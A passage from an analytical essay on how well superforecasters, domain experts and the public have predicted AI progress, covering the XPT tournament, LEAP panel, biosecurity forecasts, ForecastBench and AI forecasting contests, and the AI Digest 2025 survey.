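Steinhardt did better than Hypermind's crowd. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, so his forecast was slightly too high for MATH and somewhat too low for MMLU. He judged that the Metaculus crowd did as well as he did or slightly better. According to Metaculus' *MATH SOTA in 2023-2025*, that crowd's median for MATH later rose to 76.3%, with a lower quartile of 70.7%, so the result fell just below the middle half of its distribution. This mild overestimate depended on the rules. OpenAI's researchers had also tried a better method of choosing among answers, which scored about 10 points higher, but Steinhardt disqualified it because it was trained on data that the rules excluded.

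Steinhardt could judge the XPT participants only indirectly, because the tournament's questions were about 2024 and 2030. He compared their 2024 forecasts with newer Metaculus forecasts for the same date, made in August 2023. The Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. For the AI experts' 95th percentiles, the chances were 15% and 30%. A well-calibrated 95th percentile should leave a 5% chance of a higher score, so both groups' forecasts looked too low, especially the superforecasters'. This test assumes that the Metaculus crowd was right about 2024, and Steinhardt's overall ranking covers only two benchmarks.

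The experts' performance surprised him, since a year earlier he had thought that researchers underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. He suggested that researchers who volunteer for a tournament may be better informed than most, and that people think harder about a formal forecast than about a casual remark. The experts may also have done better because some of them had heard of Minerva before they answered. The superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55% in the tournament's first stage because they had not anticipated Minerva.

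## How did superforecasters and experts do in the 2022 tournament?

Unlike the Hypermind contest, the XPT included superforecasters in the strict sense, who answered the same questions as subject experts. It ran from June to October 2022, and participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### How the tournament worked

Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate online teams, and later merged each superforecaster team with an expert team. After a second round of debate, members submitted new individual forecasts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts four stages. Williams adds that each team wrote a shared document giving the best argument for its median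 forecast, the case for higher and lower figures, and any remaining disagreements.

Participants typically spent dozens of hours forecasting, and the organisers offered prizes for accurate forecasts and good written explanations. For questions about 2024, the organisers could wait for the result and reward whoever came closest. For distant questions they used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn more the better they predict other participants' answers. The idea is that careful people who try to predict one another will end up near the truth. But the method cannot detect an error that everybody shares, because a forecaster who shares it will predict the others well.

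The Forecasting Research Institute's publications give different numbers of superforecasters and experts. Hadshar reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Williams reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams is more likely to be right, because she also reports that 89 superforecasters completed the survey at the start of the tournament.

Far fewer than 169 people answered some questions. On biological risk, for example, participants had to answer only three of the 14 questions. Between 27 and 32 superforecasters answered a question about when artificial general intelligence would exist, but only five AI experts did. If similar numbers answered the questions on AI benchmarks, the experts' results on them depend on a handful of people.

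The tournament had 59 questions, many of which asked about several dates. The institute's 2025 report on accuracy has 172 questions, probably because it counts each date separately. Of those, 38 had resolved by mid-2025, on subjects including AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers expected debate to bring the two sides closer. Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially on questions about the distant future, where no result would soon show they were wrong.

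Discussion did change how much people agreed with others in their own group. Hadshar reports that the spread of superforecasters' estimates for the date of advanced AI shrank by 38% over the tournament, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. Convergence makes a group's forecast look more secure, but the group can converge on a wrong answer.

### The four AI results

The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probability that each group gave to what actually happened on four AI questions.

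| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The institute's summary gives no formula for these probabilities. On questions about quantities, participants entered percentiles, including a 5th, a 50th and a 95th, which together describe a probability distribution. The chance of any exact score in such a distribution is close to zero, so a figure like 9.3% must be the chance of a range of scores, probably of a score at least as high as the actual one.

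If a forecaster's median for a benchmark score is 60% and their 95th percentile is 80%, they have put 45% of their probability between those two scores. Spread evenly, that is 2.25% per point. If the result is then 76%, the forecaster had given a 9% chance to scores from 76% to 80% and a 5% chance to scores above 80%, for a total of 14% on a score of 76% or higher.

The institute must then have combined the members' answers, and the result depends on the method. If nine forecasters give an outcome a 2% chance and a tenth gives it 70%, their median is 2% and their mean is 8.8%. On MATH, the superforecasters' first-stage 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, according to *AI forecasting two years in*. The best score by the start of 2025 was 94.8%. A typical superforecaster at that stage therefore gave such a score much less than a 5% chance. Either the group raised its forecasts in later stages,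 or a minority who thought high scores were plausible pulled the figure up to 9.3%.

If the benchmark figures are chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, a well-calibrated forecaster's figures should average about 50% over many questions, because results should fall above and below the forecaster's median equally often. The superforecasters' three figures were all 20.1% or less. A well-calibrated forecaster would have all three figures that low about 0.8% of the time (0.201 cubed) if the benchmarks were independent, and 20% of the time if they always moved together. The true chance lies somewhere between, because better language models raise the scores on all three.

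For the experts, whose highest figure was 43.5%, the same calculation gives between 8% and 44%. Their benchmark forecasts were too low, but three results like these could easily be bad luck. The experts also gave each of the four outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did, though this consistent lead may come from very few people.

### The Olympiad

For the Olympiad question, forecasters predicted the year when an AI system would win a gold medal. The 2.3% and 8.6% are the two groups' probabilities that this would happen by July 2025, including any probability they put on 2023 and 2024.

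Winning gold means finishing near the top of a field of very strong students. The rules normally limit medals to half of the contestants and set gold, silver and bronze medals in a ratio of about 1:2:3, so roughly one contestant in twelve wins gold (Myers, *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*, 2026). More than 600 students competed in 2025 (The Sizzle, *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims*, 2025).

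Contestants sat the 2025 IMO papers on 15 and 16 July in Australia. Shortly before, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* noted that no AI system had yet reached a gold-medal score. Right after the closing ceremony, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached one. The company said the model had worked under the contestants' rules, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, and used general techniques rather than ones built for the Olympiad. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that Google DeepMind waited until the following Monday to announce its own gold.

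Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's systems each scored 35 points out of 42, the lowest score that earned a student gold that year. The Olympiad's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI arranged its own marking. Google DeepMind's result is enough to settle the forecast, even if OpenAI's is excluded for that reason.

In an online discussion in November 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected fairly smooth progress, gave about an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold by the 2025 Olympiad. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expected more sudden jumps, gave at least 16%. Almost a year later, after Minerva had shown what language models could do on MATH, the XPT's superforecasters still gave a much lower chance than either of them, while the XPT's experts were close to Christiano's estimate. None of these forecasters had said that gold by 2025 was likely,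 though Yudkowsky's figure was a minimum.

The Metaculus crowd also forecast when an AI would win Olympiad gold. Its median answer to *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) was 2026, and the middle half of its distribution ran from 2025 to 2028. The question's condition is harder to meet than the XPT's because it requires an open-source system, and neither of the systems that won gold in July 2025 was open-source. Metaculus forecasters could also keep revising their answers after the XPT closed, so comparing the two forecasts is not a fair test of skill.

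### Climate technology

On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and expected more change than occurred. Green hydrogen, made with renewable electricity, stayed expensive. Direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, hardly grew.

| Quantity in 2024 | Result | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen per kilogram | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
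| Carbon dioxide captured from air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The superforecasters overestimated direct air capture by a factor of 32 and the experts by a factor of 60. Unless plants had closed since 2022, capture in 2022 was at most 0.01 million tonnes, so a no-change forecast would have been very close, with an error no larger than that.

In all six comparisons, four on AI and two on climate, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate. The results still don't fit well with the idea that superforecasters simply expect everything to stay as it is, because someone with that habit would not have predicted 0.32 million tonnes.

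### Overall accuracy and the simple algorithms

Over the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Experts were more accurate on AI, but either that lead was too small a part of the total to show up, or it was offset because superforecasters did better on other topics, such as climate technology.

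Individual forecasters did not beat the two simple algorithms, the no-change forecast and the trend forecast. The institute partly attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

The no-change algorithm must have done badly on some of the AI questions. MMLU performance, for example, rose from 67.5% at the start of the tournament to 86.4% within a year. The algorithm's good overall score therefore came from other subjects. An average over questions in which most things stay the same is a poor guide to how well people will forecast the few quantities that change quickly.

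Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts. The institute found weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but did not find that it beat the trend algorithm.

Combining forecasts removes only some kinds of error. Let b be the error that all members of a group share, s the typical size of each member's own additional error, and n the number of members. If the members' own errors are independent, the expected squared errors are:

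one forecaster: b² + s²

average of n forecasters: b² + s²/n

If 30 people have individual errors of typically 10 points and also share an error of 3 points, one forecaster is typically off by about 10.4 points and their average by 3.5. If the shared error is 20 points, those figures rise to about 22.4 and 20.1. The median behaves similarly, so it helps a lot on questions where people are wrong in different directions and very little where nearly everyone is too low. Nearly all the superforecasters, at least, seem to have been too low on the AI benchmarks.

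The institute also checked whether participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was correlated with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The short-run results therefore give no reason to trust the more worried participants over the less worried ones on long-term risks, or the reverse.

### The questions that resolve in 2030

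The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on advanced AI, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The organisers used a named person as judge because there is no agreed test for AGI. The institute will also track the date of the first publicly known "advanced AI", which must be a single system that can do all of the following:

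- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who try to catch it out
- answer questions well across diverse fields of expertise
- solve programming problems at the level of a job interview
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less.

Hadshar gives the forecasts for both.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
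| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Median year of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| 90% interval for that year | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 | 2029–2100 |

If a system meets the four conditions before 2030, the date will fall outside the superforecasters' 90% interval and just inside or just outside the experts'. At about the time of the tournament, in January 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a much higher chance of AGI by 2030, 31%, although it counted passing a demanding Turing test as AGI.

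The teams' written arguments help explain the low numbers. Forecasters who expected advanced AI sooner pointed to impressive recent progress, which they noted had already outpaced earlier predictions. Others replied that this relied too heavily on the recent past and neglected the longer record. They also disagreed about whether systems would keep improving as developers made them larger or would need new breakthroughs. Forecasters trained to look for long runs of comparable cases would naturally favor the longer record, but it would have misled them on the three benchmarks.

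The forecasts also depended heavily on how the organisers worded the question. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters gave a median chance of 13% that AGI would exist by 2070. Superforecasters who answered both the survey and the tournament question had given a higher chance, 21%, to Bostrom affirming that AGI existed by 2050, a deadline twenty years earlier. Part of the gap may come from the survey's definition of AGI, which required cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound change. But the survey answers were also inconsistent with each other. About 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, while only about 26% put its chance by 2070 at half or more. This inconsistency suggests that their beliefs about AGI were unsettled, so the 1% forecast for 2030 is probably less firm than it looks.

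Several other questions for 2030 cover topics that the two groups have already forecast wrongly, including the cost of green hydrogen, the amount of carbon dioxide that facilities capture from the air, and the share of electricity from solar and wind. Others cover global temperature, US spending on computer research, and the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work. Both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030.

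## Have superforecasters and experts kept underestimating AI since 2025?

Participants in the XPT made their last forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they may have underestimated AI because they had seen little of what language models could do. That explanation doesn't apply to people who made forecasts in 2025 and 2026, because they had been able to use these systems for years. From September 2025 they could also read the Forecasting Research Institute's report on how much the XPT's forecasts had underestimated AI progress.

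### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people about AI roughly once a month and is due to run for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that they wanted its 339 experts to be people policymakers would be likely to consult, so they invited highly cited AI researchers, economists, employees of AI companies and staff at policy organisations. They also invited 67 superforecasters from Good Judgment Inc.'s list. Members of the public answer the same questions. According to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part in the second survey, in August and September 2025.

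The organisers write the resolution criteria before anyone answers. They tie members' pay to accuracy, using scoring rules that, like the Brier score, reward honest answers. When no outside fact can settle a question, they use the panel's later opinion. For example, LEAP will count artificial general intelligence as having arrived when more than half of the panelists agree that it exists.

The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and the median superforecaster 90 minutes, compared with dozens of hours in the XPT. Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 experts on the organisers' lists took part. The organisers reweight the answers to make respondents resemble the original list, and report that this does not change the main results. But reweighting can only correct for characteristics they can observe, which may not include an expert's enthusiasm for AI.

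The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers its panel's ninth wave, which closed on 10 June 2026. The institute says the next wave will be about AI's benefits. It plans to compare members' short-term accuracy with their long-term views, but it does not appear to have published accuracy scores for the panel yet. For now, the evidence consists of individual questions whose results are known.

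Those questions are a biased sample. If a question asks for the highest score any AI system will reach by the end of 2026, a forecast can turn out too low at any time, but no one can know it was too high until the year ends. The first errors to appear will therefore be underestimates, even if forecasters err equally often in both directions.

### Programming, longer tasks and mathematics

In its fourth wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, LEAP asked forecasters to predict the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test whose problems change over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. Later problem sets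 may produce lower scores, but the question is about the highest score so far, so its answer can't be below 33%.

A reader noted in a comment below the institute's post that this set had only 15 hard problems. When LEAP asked the question, the four best models had each solved one of them, and GPT-5.2 has since solved five. The median expert's 14% amounts to about two problems, so the experts expected a little over a quarter of the rise that has already happened. Luck could account for some of the gap. A system that solves such problems 14% of the time would get at least five out of 15 right in about 5% of attempts, and if ten equally good systems tried independently, at least one would do so about 39% of the time. But the panelists were forecasting a record, which on a small test usually includes some luck, so they should have allowed for it.

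Some of them expected much more. A quarter of superforecasters predicted a score of at least 60% by 2030.

In its eighth wave, LEAP asked about the 80% time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. It is the length of the software tasks that an AI system completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic.

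That result was already above the public's forecast. It does not yet show that the experts or superforecasters were wrong, but with more than seven months left, the record needs to rise only 10% to pass the experts' median and 13% to pass the superforecasters'.

The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Combined with the forecasts for the end of 2026, these dates show how quickly each group expected progress to slow.

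| Group | Doubling time implied for the rest of 2026 | Doubling time implied from then until eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | about 7 months | 29 to 39 months |
| Superforecasters | about 7 months | 10 to 20 months |

The ranges depend on whether the horizon reaches eight hours early or late in the stated year. They are rough, because a group's median answers to two questions need not come from the same person. Still, the experts appear to have expected the horizon to grow at least four times more slowly after 2026. Although the superforecasters had expected slower AI progress than the experts did in the XPT, they expected a smaller slowdown in this survey. Both groups also expected AI to have a greater effect on society than they had predicted nine months earlier.

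LEAP's mathematics question was about FrontierMath, an Epoch AI benchmark whose problems might take a doctoral student several days. In 2025 the median expert expected the best score to reach 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. According to Murphy and colleagues, 23% of experts predicted at least 90%, which the organisers call saturation. This definition covers Tiers 1 to 3 but not Tier 4, the hardest problems.

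In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, as QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* A system that solves nearly all of the hardest problems has very probably also passed 75% on the easier tiers, four years earlier than forecast, though the Tier 4 score does not formally settle that question.

The test also changed in the meantime. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a new version of FrontierMath that fixed errors in 42% of the problems. If all of those errors had caused the benchmark to reject correct answers, no system could have scored above 58% on the original version, and a forecast of 75% would have been too high. Some of the errors were presumably less serious, but the corrections may explain part of the later rise in scores.

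LEAP's questions about politics are harder to check because details of wording matter more. In the ninth wave, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

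### The virology test

A few months before LEAP began, the institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the danger that AI could help somebody cause an epidemic. The survey ran between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. One question was when an AI system would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety created the test, which covers fixing problems with laboratory procedures. According to *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

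In the survey reported in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected AI to match the best team after 2030. By April 2025, about two months after the survey ended, the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 already did. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* adds that AI had probably also reached another of the study's thresholds, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

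The respondents were off by more than five years, but much of their error was about what AI could already do. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, already beat the median virologist on the test, and that a version of Anthropic's Claude from October 2024 did better than 75% of them. Both models existed when the respondents made their forecasts, but the test's makers had not yet published any scores. Somebody who knew those scores would have had much less reason to think that matching the best team was five years away. This survey cannot separate the error of expecting too little progress from the error of not knowing how much had already happened.

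The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists. If the experts meant these estimates, the result should have led them to raise their estimate of the annual risk fivefold within months.

### A trial with real laboratory work

When the institute asked about practical help in a laboratory, forecasters overestimated AI. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran a randomised trial to test whether language models would help 153 novices do laboratory work. The participants had eight weeks to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus. Half had only the internet, and the others also had the language models available in mid-2025, some without their usual safeguards. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked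 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all respondents | 12% | 27% |

The results are consistent with five successes among 76 people and four among 77, a difference of one novice. With so few successes, the trial might not have detected a modest benefit from language models. But the respondents' median forecast of 27% would have required about 21 successes, and chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

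Superforecasters came closest in both columns, mainly because they better estimated how often novices fail. They expected language models to add 8 percentage points to novices' success rate and virologists expected 10, so the two groups were about equally wrong about AI's effect. The virologists' larger error was assuming that nearly a third of novices would succeed without AI. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant at the 5% level.

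Forecasters underestimated AI's scores on a written test of laboratory knowledge but overestimated how much it would help beginners do laboratory work, so a general tendency to underestimate AI cannot explain all of these forecasts.

The survey also raises doubts about the earlier risk estimates. Its respondents put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, the same figure the earlier experts gave before anyone knew o3's result. The comparison is loose because the two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions of an outbreak. But the new estimate shows no sign of the fivefold increase that the experts had said a result like o3's would justify.

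### When will AI beat the superforecasters?

LEAP has also asked when AI systems will outdo human forecasters on ForecastBench, where the institute scores AI systems' predictions about events that have not yet happened. The human baseline is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters in 2024. In results from the fifth wave, published on 23 February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat that baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

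Good Judgment's essay *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that this did not show great confidence in AI. Many panelists thought AI could win because the benchmark favoured it. They pointed to its many questions about weather, sport and financial data, where quick access to data helps more than judgment. One panelist noted that the institute tests several AI systems every two weeks, so a system would eventually pass the threshold by chance. But another superforecaster predicted that the last part of the improvement would be "brutally hard", because an AI system would have to know when not to be confident.

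In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, combines several language models. Its p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least as large in that direction would occur by chance about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16.

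A high p-value shows only that the data do not reveal a difference, and a test with few questions can easily miss a real one. Parity in this sense is therefore a weaker finding than outperformance, which would require an AI system to be reliably more accurate than the superforecasters. The institute says its results fit parity better than outperformance, so they do not settle the question it put to LEAP. If an AI system clearly overtakes the superforecasters before 2028, all three groups' median forecasts will have been too late.

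ForecastBench has two kinds of question. The institute generates "dataset questions" automatically from sources such as stock prices and economic statistics, and takes "market questions" from public forecasting sites. Many market questions concern one-off events that call for more judgment. In February, according to Good Judgment, the superforecasters were still almost 50% more accurate on market questions than the nearest AI system. AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and in July Cassi's system became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

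### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment Inc. sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in their reputation. Its reply, *Not So Fast* (2026), first objects to the human baseline. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, largely alone and with little opportunity to revise them. Newer AI systems answer different questions, so the institute adjusts scores for difficulty to make them comparable. The institute says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also has evidence that its usual methods are better, since the Good Judgment Project's experiments found that teamwork improved accuracy.

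However, the baseline already gives people an important advantage because it is the median of a group, which in the XPT was much more accurate than individual forecasts. A reader commenting on *How well can large language models predict the future* made this point about an earlier version of the benchmark, which compared one AI system with a crowd of superforecasters. The objection is weaker for Cassi's system, which also combines several forecasts.

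Good Judgment's objection to the questions is harder to answer. Its examples of market questions include whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which anyone can estimate from climate data. The superforecaster baseline also rests on only 57 resolved market questions, compared with 521 dataset questions, according to *The copier line* (2026). The two categories count equally towards the overall score, so each market question has about nine times the weight of a dataset question. A few surprising outcomes on market questions could change which side is ahead.

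AI systems may also be copying market prices. In an earlier test, the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. A system that copies a good market will score well without adding any information. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions in which an AI system did about as well as the market and, according to its own explanation, relied heavily on market data. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters were 100% sure of a cut, while the market probability was a little above 90%. The cut happened, but the superforecasters' advantage on that single question was small. If the market was at 92%, their Brier score was better by only 0.013.

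### Live tournaments

Tournaments in which people and AI systems answer the same new questions avoid several of these problems, because they need no adjustment for difficulty and nobody can look up the answers. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) casts doubt on earlier papers that claimed AI had beaten superforecasters, because those papers tested AI on events that had already happened, and the systems may have had information about the outcomes.

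Metaculus has run such a contest since 2024. It compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems, which it calls bots, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The scores in the table come from the review and the latest results from Metaculus (2026). A negative score means the bots were less accurate.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
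|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

The bots did not catch up over the first four contests. In mid-2025, a no-change forecast would have put the next gap at about 20 points, and a trend forecast would have put it higher. But the gap almost closed, so both forecasts would have been far too high.

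The professionals still won narrowly in spring 2026, and nine of the ten beat every individual bot. They were more accurate on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but when the bots won, it was often by a larger margin. The bots did better on questions about quantities and worse on yes/no and multiple-choice questions, though the samples are too small to conclude much.

Metaculus also enters its own bots, and their instructions for yes/no questions include a version of the advice that worked well for human forecasters in geopolitics. Each bot must first state the outcome if nothing changes, and is then reminded that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". All 65 of these bots had the same instructions, so the contest cannot show whether the advice helped.

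On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others finished second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winner and says he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. Hundreds of people and AI systems entered, but the human competitors were not necessarily the best in the world, so the win doesn't show that AI can beat superforecasters. The questions also covered only four months, so the result is weak evidence about forecasts over several years.

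Skilled forecasters have been changing their minds about how well AI can forecast. The writer of the newsletter Telling the Future (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later he thought they were close. He had expected human judgment to matter more than it did, but AI systems can replace some of it with research that would take him a week. Even so, he compares AI's recent tournament successes to "exhibition results".

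The Forecasting Research Institute plans to collect new superforecaster predictions for ForecastBench in autumn 2026 to replace the 2024 baseline. But Good Judgment says it would prefer a contest in which superforecasters can keep updating their forecasts and decision-makers choose the questions.

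## Do people who follow AI closely make the same error?

Some people follow AI as their job or main interest and already believe it is changing quickly. If trained forecasters underestimate AI progress because they expect the present to continue, these people should make this error less often.

In late 2024, AI Digest, which publishes a monthly AI newsletter, invited its followers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the answers with the organisers, 421 people took part. About 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 90% expected this by 2040. The XPT superforecasters' median date for a much less demanding milestone had been 2060.

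### The forecasts for 2025

The survey's five benchmarks covered skills useful for AI research. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, and a score of 1 equals human expert performance. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld has simple computer chores such as adding page numbers to a document. The fifth benchmark was FrontierMath. Respondents also forecast the combined annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

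OpenAI announced o3 shortly after the survey opened, and the starting values below include its scores.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Share of the rise expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
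| Combined revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

Most of the benchmark forecasts were close. The one for Cybench was 20 points too low, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high. Hypermind's forecasters had expected a far smaller share of the rise on MATH in their first year. AI Digest's respondents also had a better sense of their own uncertainty. Some gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges did contain it, but only 58% did on revenue, where the median forecast was about half the result.

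The overall median FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but this is less impressive than it looks because the median mixed two groups that erred in opposite directions. AI Digest's interim review, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, reports that o3's 24% had already passed the median forecast from people who answered before OpenAI announced it. That group was too low by about 30 points, while people who answered afterwards were too high by about 10. Epoch AI's reviewer also overreacted to o3, predicting in May 2025 that the best score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year.

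Two of the other results are hard to interpret. The RE-Bench result comes from one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and another model might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the scores before and after that date measure slightly different things.

Respondents who expected machines to outdo all human workers by 2030 forecast higher benchmark results than those who gave later dates. Their forecasts were slightly less accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

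### The reasons respondents gave

A few dozen people explained their answers. On Cybench, many wrote that the tasks were hard but did not extrapolate from earlier scores. Many also thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

Respondents argued that the tasks in SWE-bench Verified suited the new reasoning models and that companies train their models to do well on it. Some added that scores usually climb quickly from around 70% to the ceiling. Epoch AI's reviewer found these arguments sound and could not fully explain why the score stopped at 81%. One clue is that all the models Epoch AI has run on the benchmark have together solved 87% of its problems. To reach a forecast of 88%, a single system would have had to solve more problems than all of those models combined.

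Forecasts for OSWorld differed because people had different views of what it tested. People with high forecasts thought companies could solve its remaining difficulties with more engineering. People with low forecasts thought it required visual skills that language models lacked, though a system can do many of the tasks without looking at the screen.

The organisers supplied an outdated baseline of $4.7 billion for the revenue forecast, using OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold. The same growth from the correct baseline gives about $22 billion, which closes roughly half of the proportional gap between the forecast and actual revenue. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold, while many respondents were extrapolating a doubling or tripling.

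The organisers also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise and 65% that the rating for models acting autonomously would, and both did. The median was only 30% for a rise from "medium" to "high" for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but that happened too. Many respondents had doubted that a model could give real help to people without expertise. OpenAI's rating is weak evidence that they were wrong, since language models did not help the novices in the Active Site trial.

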